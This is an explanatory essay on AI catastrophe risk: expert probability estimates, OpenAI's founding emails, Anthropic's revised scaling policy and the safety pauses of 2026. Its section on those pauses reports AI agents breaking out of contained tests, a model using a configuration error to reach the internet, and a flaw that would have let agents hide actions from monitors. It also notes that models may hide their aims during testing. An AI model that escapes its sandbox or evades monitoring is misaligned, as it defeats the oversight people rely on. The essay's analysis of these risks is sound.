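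Other senior Chinese scientists worry about different dangers, or think the fear of losing control is overdone. In April 2026 Andrew Yao, who won computer science's Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Western colleagues in London. The scientists and policy experts there signed a statement warning that groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

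At a forum in Hong Kong that December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came first and that fears should not hold it back. According to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (2026), he would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits their designers set. MIRI worries about the same systems, so Gao may disagree with it mainly about whether anyone is close to building them. If Zhipu succeeds in making a model that trains itself, regulators will have to decide whether his exception applies.

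Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought the pace of AI development should depend on evidence and markets, and that people should ignore influential figures with their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't prevented innovation (72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026)). The comparison works well for ordinary failures, but investigators made flying safe by studying crashes, and MIRI doubts that anyone would survive an AI catastrophe to study it.

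### Can anyone estimate this?

The people with the strongest claims to expertise give wildly different numbers:

| Who | Year | Event | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Under 1% |
| AI Impacts respondents (median) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
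| MIRI's research leadership | 2025 | Extinction, if governments don't step in | Over 90% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 99% |

Developers' estimates of the danger differ partly because they measure different things. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Amodei's has no time limit. The meaning of an estimate can also change as people repeat it. Common Dreams describes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance of AI wiping out humanity, while Zhong Yan gives the same figures as his estimate of the chance that people completely lose control of AI. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave two figures that a newspaper could have quoted as his P(doom): a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

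The gap remains even when the terms are carefully defined. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in predicting political and economic events. It defined extinction precisely and rewarded participants for persuasive arguments. After months of discussion, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Neither group had much success persuading the other.

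Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain can check whether it rains on about a tenth of such days. Nobody can do that for human extinction, and waiting doesn't help much. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction over the next ten years, spread evenly, and another thinks it is 0.1 percent. The first expects about a 95 percent chance that humanity survives the first five years, and the second expects nearly 100 percent. If humanity does survive them, an observer who began by trusting both people equally should now give the first a 49 percent chance of being right instead of 50.

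Predictions about nearer events are more informative. In November 2026 Christiano said that AI progress was on course to become extremely fast and that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks humanity could realistically lose control during 2027 but probably won't, and says some people are shortening their forecasts too much. A year without a takeover would be weak evidence of which of them had judged the danger better. But Christiano's forecast of very rapid progress could be proved wrong by the end of 2027, and so could LeCun's view that language models will not get close to human-level AI. Laboratories can also test whether their models develop aims that nobody gave them, and whether the usual safety training removes those aims or only teaches the models to hide them. People at the laboratories would see the results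 first, and everyone else would depend on them to publish.

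## Why developers who expect danger keep building

In May 2015, three months after his blog post on the threat from superhuman machine intelligence, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about building it. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Seven months later they launched OpenAI.

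Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, along with others that OpenAI released to defend itself. Both sides chose which emails to show, but they were written before the dispute.

### Someone other than Google

At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced his fears to a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, by Musk's account, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk told the court this was why OpenAI exists. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had instead sued because he resented his co-founders for succeeding without him.

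The emails support Musk's account of his fears. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

Musk's co-founders applied the same reasoning to him. In 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, which Musk wanted to run. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis might create one at DeepMind, so they argued that it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

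Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company considers AI dangerous, and its constitution for Claude calls the decision to build it anyway a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI (2024). That month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A few weeks later he said he would build an AI that tried to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of the universe.

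The rival that developers worry about has changed over the years. Altman worried about Google in 2015, and Amodei now worries mainly about authoritarian states. China came up in emails between OpenAI's founders as early as July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit in 2018, and later become a government project, for which he wrote "when: ??" instead of a date.

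### Testing the argument

For Altman's argument to hold, a worse developer must be likely to succeed if a new one stays out, and the new developer must avoid speeding everybody up too much and stay more careful than its rivals.

Suppose a rival would certainly build the system, with a 30 percent risk of disaster. A new company would run a 20 percent risk and has a one-in-four chance of winning. If it joins without affecting anyone else, the overall risk falls to 27.5 percent. In general, joining reduces the risk only if:

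chance of winning × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk that joining adds for everyone

Here the left side is 2.5 percentage points. If the extra competition adds 4 points to everyone's risk, the total rises to 31.5 percent, even though the new company really is more careful. The argument is also sensitive to whether the rival would have succeeded. If there was only an 80 percent chance of that, the risk was 24 percent to begin with. A new company that made success certain would then raise it to 27.5 percent without hurrying anybody. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger of dictatorship, which worried OpenAI's founders at least as much as losing control.)

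The emails show competition speeding up almost at once. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and he asked Musk if he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later, Musk wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to release their own chatbot. Google might have reached the same point a year or two later without OpenAI, but it would have been under less pressure.

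In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the results. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had moved to Tesla, pointed out that if OpenAI published its research but couldn't compete, it might be helping Google "for free".

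It is hard to say whether OpenAI stayed more careful than Google, the company it was meant to beat. In the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, OpenAI scores only slightly above Google DeepMind, and xAI scores far below both. DeepMind might have been less careful without critics and competitors, so the grades don't show what would have happened if Altman had never sent his email. But they give little support to the idea that Google was the dangerous developer.

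In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed expanding OpenAI from about 40 people to 900 in four years and building a massive data centre. He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years. Five years later OpenAI admitted that its techniques would not work on superintelligence.

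The best evidence for joining the race is Anthropic's influence on other companies. In 2023 it was the first to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Rivals would have found the same document easier to ignore if a university or campaign group had written it.

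### If everyone reasons this way

If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. The argument still gives each of them a reason to join the race, which adds competitors. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, more competitors usually mean more danger. The pattern continued after xAI, when Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

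One group's mistake can also be enough to start a harmful company, even if every other group judges correctly. Suppose ten groups have the money and talent to start another company, and that doing so would in fact do harm. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 89 percent. The group that does will tend to be the one with the highest opinion of itself or the lowest opinion of its rivals.

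### Other reasons to keep building

Developers might use the "someone worse" argument to justify their work to themselves while having other motives for it. One way to find out is to ask what they would do if their rivals stopped building.

A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is manageable would carry on, though perhaps more slowly. This seems to be part of Amodei's position. In a November 2026 essay he gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes "it is possible to build AI safely". Only the first depends on a rival. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

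*Money* is a poor explanation for why people joined OpenAI at the start. The founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Money explains more of what came later. According to another article by Fortune (2026), Brockman asked himself in his private notes in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and the judge quoted this line in her order sending Musk's case to trial. Also that September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions and had neglected the question of who would control AGI.

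Altman, by contrast, told the jury that he had given OpenAI $3.75 million at the start and that his only stake in it is an indirect one through Y Combinator (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). But people want status as well as money. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

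*Motivated reasoning* is harder to detect, because the person doing it is sincere. A clue would be a series of uncertain judgements that all favour building. Musk wrote in 2016 that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A company that follows this rule will usually conclude that it has to hurry. The rule makes sense in business, where relaxing can lead to bankruptcy, but it is a bad one if haste is the danger.

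*Divided responsibility* also makes it easier to keep building. An engineer who resigns will probably be replaced within weeks, and her company knows that its rivals would continue without it. Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the laboratories "feel really trapped in this race", and that a company that stopped would lose its business to competitors. People in this position have reason to welcome rules that bind everyone. Amodei has asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has kept up. The Future of Life Institute found less consistency at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and advised both to bring their positions on legislation into line with what they say about safety.

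Finally, *alarm might be marketing*. An opinion piece in Mint reports that analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, regard the companies' safety appeals as "tactical market strategies". They add that audits could keep out open-weight start-ups that can't afford them. The founders expressed the same fears in private emails before they had anything to sell, which is good evidence against the simplest version of this theory. But Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" in that 2018 email, so the fears could be both sincere and useful.

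### The people who left

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his alignment team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike then went to work for Anthropic. He had objected to how OpenAI was building AI, but he didn't conclude that nobody should build it.

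Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. Gulf News reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, alleging that it was "not acting responsibly".

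These people knew their companies from the inside, and Kokotajlo at least was prepared to give up a lot to leave. Employees who find the "someone worse" argument unconvincing are more likely to quit, so those who stay are increasingly the people it persuades. If nearly everyone at a laboratory accepted the argument, that would therefore be weak evidence that it is sound.

### Promises to pause

If developers keep building only because they expect to be more careful than their rivals, it matters whether they keep their promises to be careful. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

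Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic loosened its promise using the same argument that Altman used in 2015 to start a company.

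The old promise was always weaker than it sounded. The first version allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. As Williams and Freund explain, the second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

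Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-class research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it will delay until it matches their protections. It does not promise to stop in the most worrying case, a close race against a careless rival, though it does promise to publish its assessment of the risk and pursue its own safety goals.

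Anthropic also made the change because reaching a threshold under the old rules could have triggered very expensive protections or a pause, which gave the company an incentive to decide that it hadn't reached one. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that its own procedure encouraged motivated reasoning. The new policy reduces that incentive by removing some of the consequences of reaching a threshold. The old policy required a detailed safety case once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. The equivalent threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and a safety case at that point is only a recommendation for the industry.

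Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it were honest about that than leave in place a promise it was going to break. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn their promises to pause on their own. The institute's Sabina Nong told Krishan that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had attached conditions about competitors, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their promises. The institute's reviewers were also unimpressed by the companies' recent calls for a pause that everyone would join, since no company had offered to go first or specified what would trigger the pause or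 who would judge it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did slow down after AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems over the summer, mostly during tests that were supposed to be contained.

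In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Later that month it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

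During the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and found no easy route that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until the 23rd. The day before the announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that a review they did earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't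 verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, moved technical staff to security and alignment, and began setting up computers designed to make its models harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

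Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). On those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers. The February policy did not obviously require this, since Anthropic had no clear lead over its American rivals. Anthropic therefore did something close to pausing nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even while the promise stood.

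Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, but Amodei thinks the industry needs a delay of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so progress that once took twelve weeks would take six.

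Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price only the week before, rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading in a new and volatile share doesn't reveal why the company acted, though a cynic could take the rise as proof that safety is good publicity. Nolan also notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety campaigners, once Anthropic's closest allies, so it may also have been a response to them.

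These pauses count against the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible, but they were short, and each company chose when to start and stop. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. But a better test of the "someone worse" argument would be whether OpenAI and Google also slow down while Anthropic waits. If they use the time to get ahead, Anthropic will have a stronger excuse for not waiting next time.

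### The atmosphere and the "Compton constant"

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also kept working on something they thought might destroy the world, and they tried to calculate the chance. Arthur Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the odds of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated odds were slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later insisted that ignition had never been possible, so Compton's figure is doubtful.

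In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which they named the "Compton constant". Tegmark argued that it isn't enough for a company to feel good about its system. He hoped that if several companies published similar figures, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules. To show how such a calculation might begin, his team had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games. When the gap in ability was large, the supervisor succeeded about half the time in one game and less than 15 percent of the time in the other three.

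These games are very different from the wartime calculation. The physicists asked whether burning nitrogen would release energy faster than it lost energy as radiation. They knew the relevant laws, made pessimistic assumptions where they lacked data, and still found that the fire would go out. Nobody has an equation that predicts which aims an AI system will acquire in training. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which nitrogen does not. And the risk from AI depends partly on how much time competition leaves developers for safety work, whereas the speed of the German program couldn't change whether nitrogen would keep burning.

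Even good physicists can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. An AI company's "Compton constant" would be an opinion expressed as a number, and companies that wanted to continue could choose methods that produced a low number.

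Publishing it might still be worthwhile, because it would force developers to state what they are relying on. But someone who builds AI because a rival would be worse needs more than Compton's single number. She needs to know the risk if her company wins, the risk if the rival wins, and how much her own participation adds to both. The closest thing so far is the Risk Report that Anthropic now promises to publish every three to six months, which covers both the total risk and the part the company adds. Anthropic could declare in one of these reports that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still keep building. It writes the reports itself, and its policy requires an independent review only in narrow circumstances.
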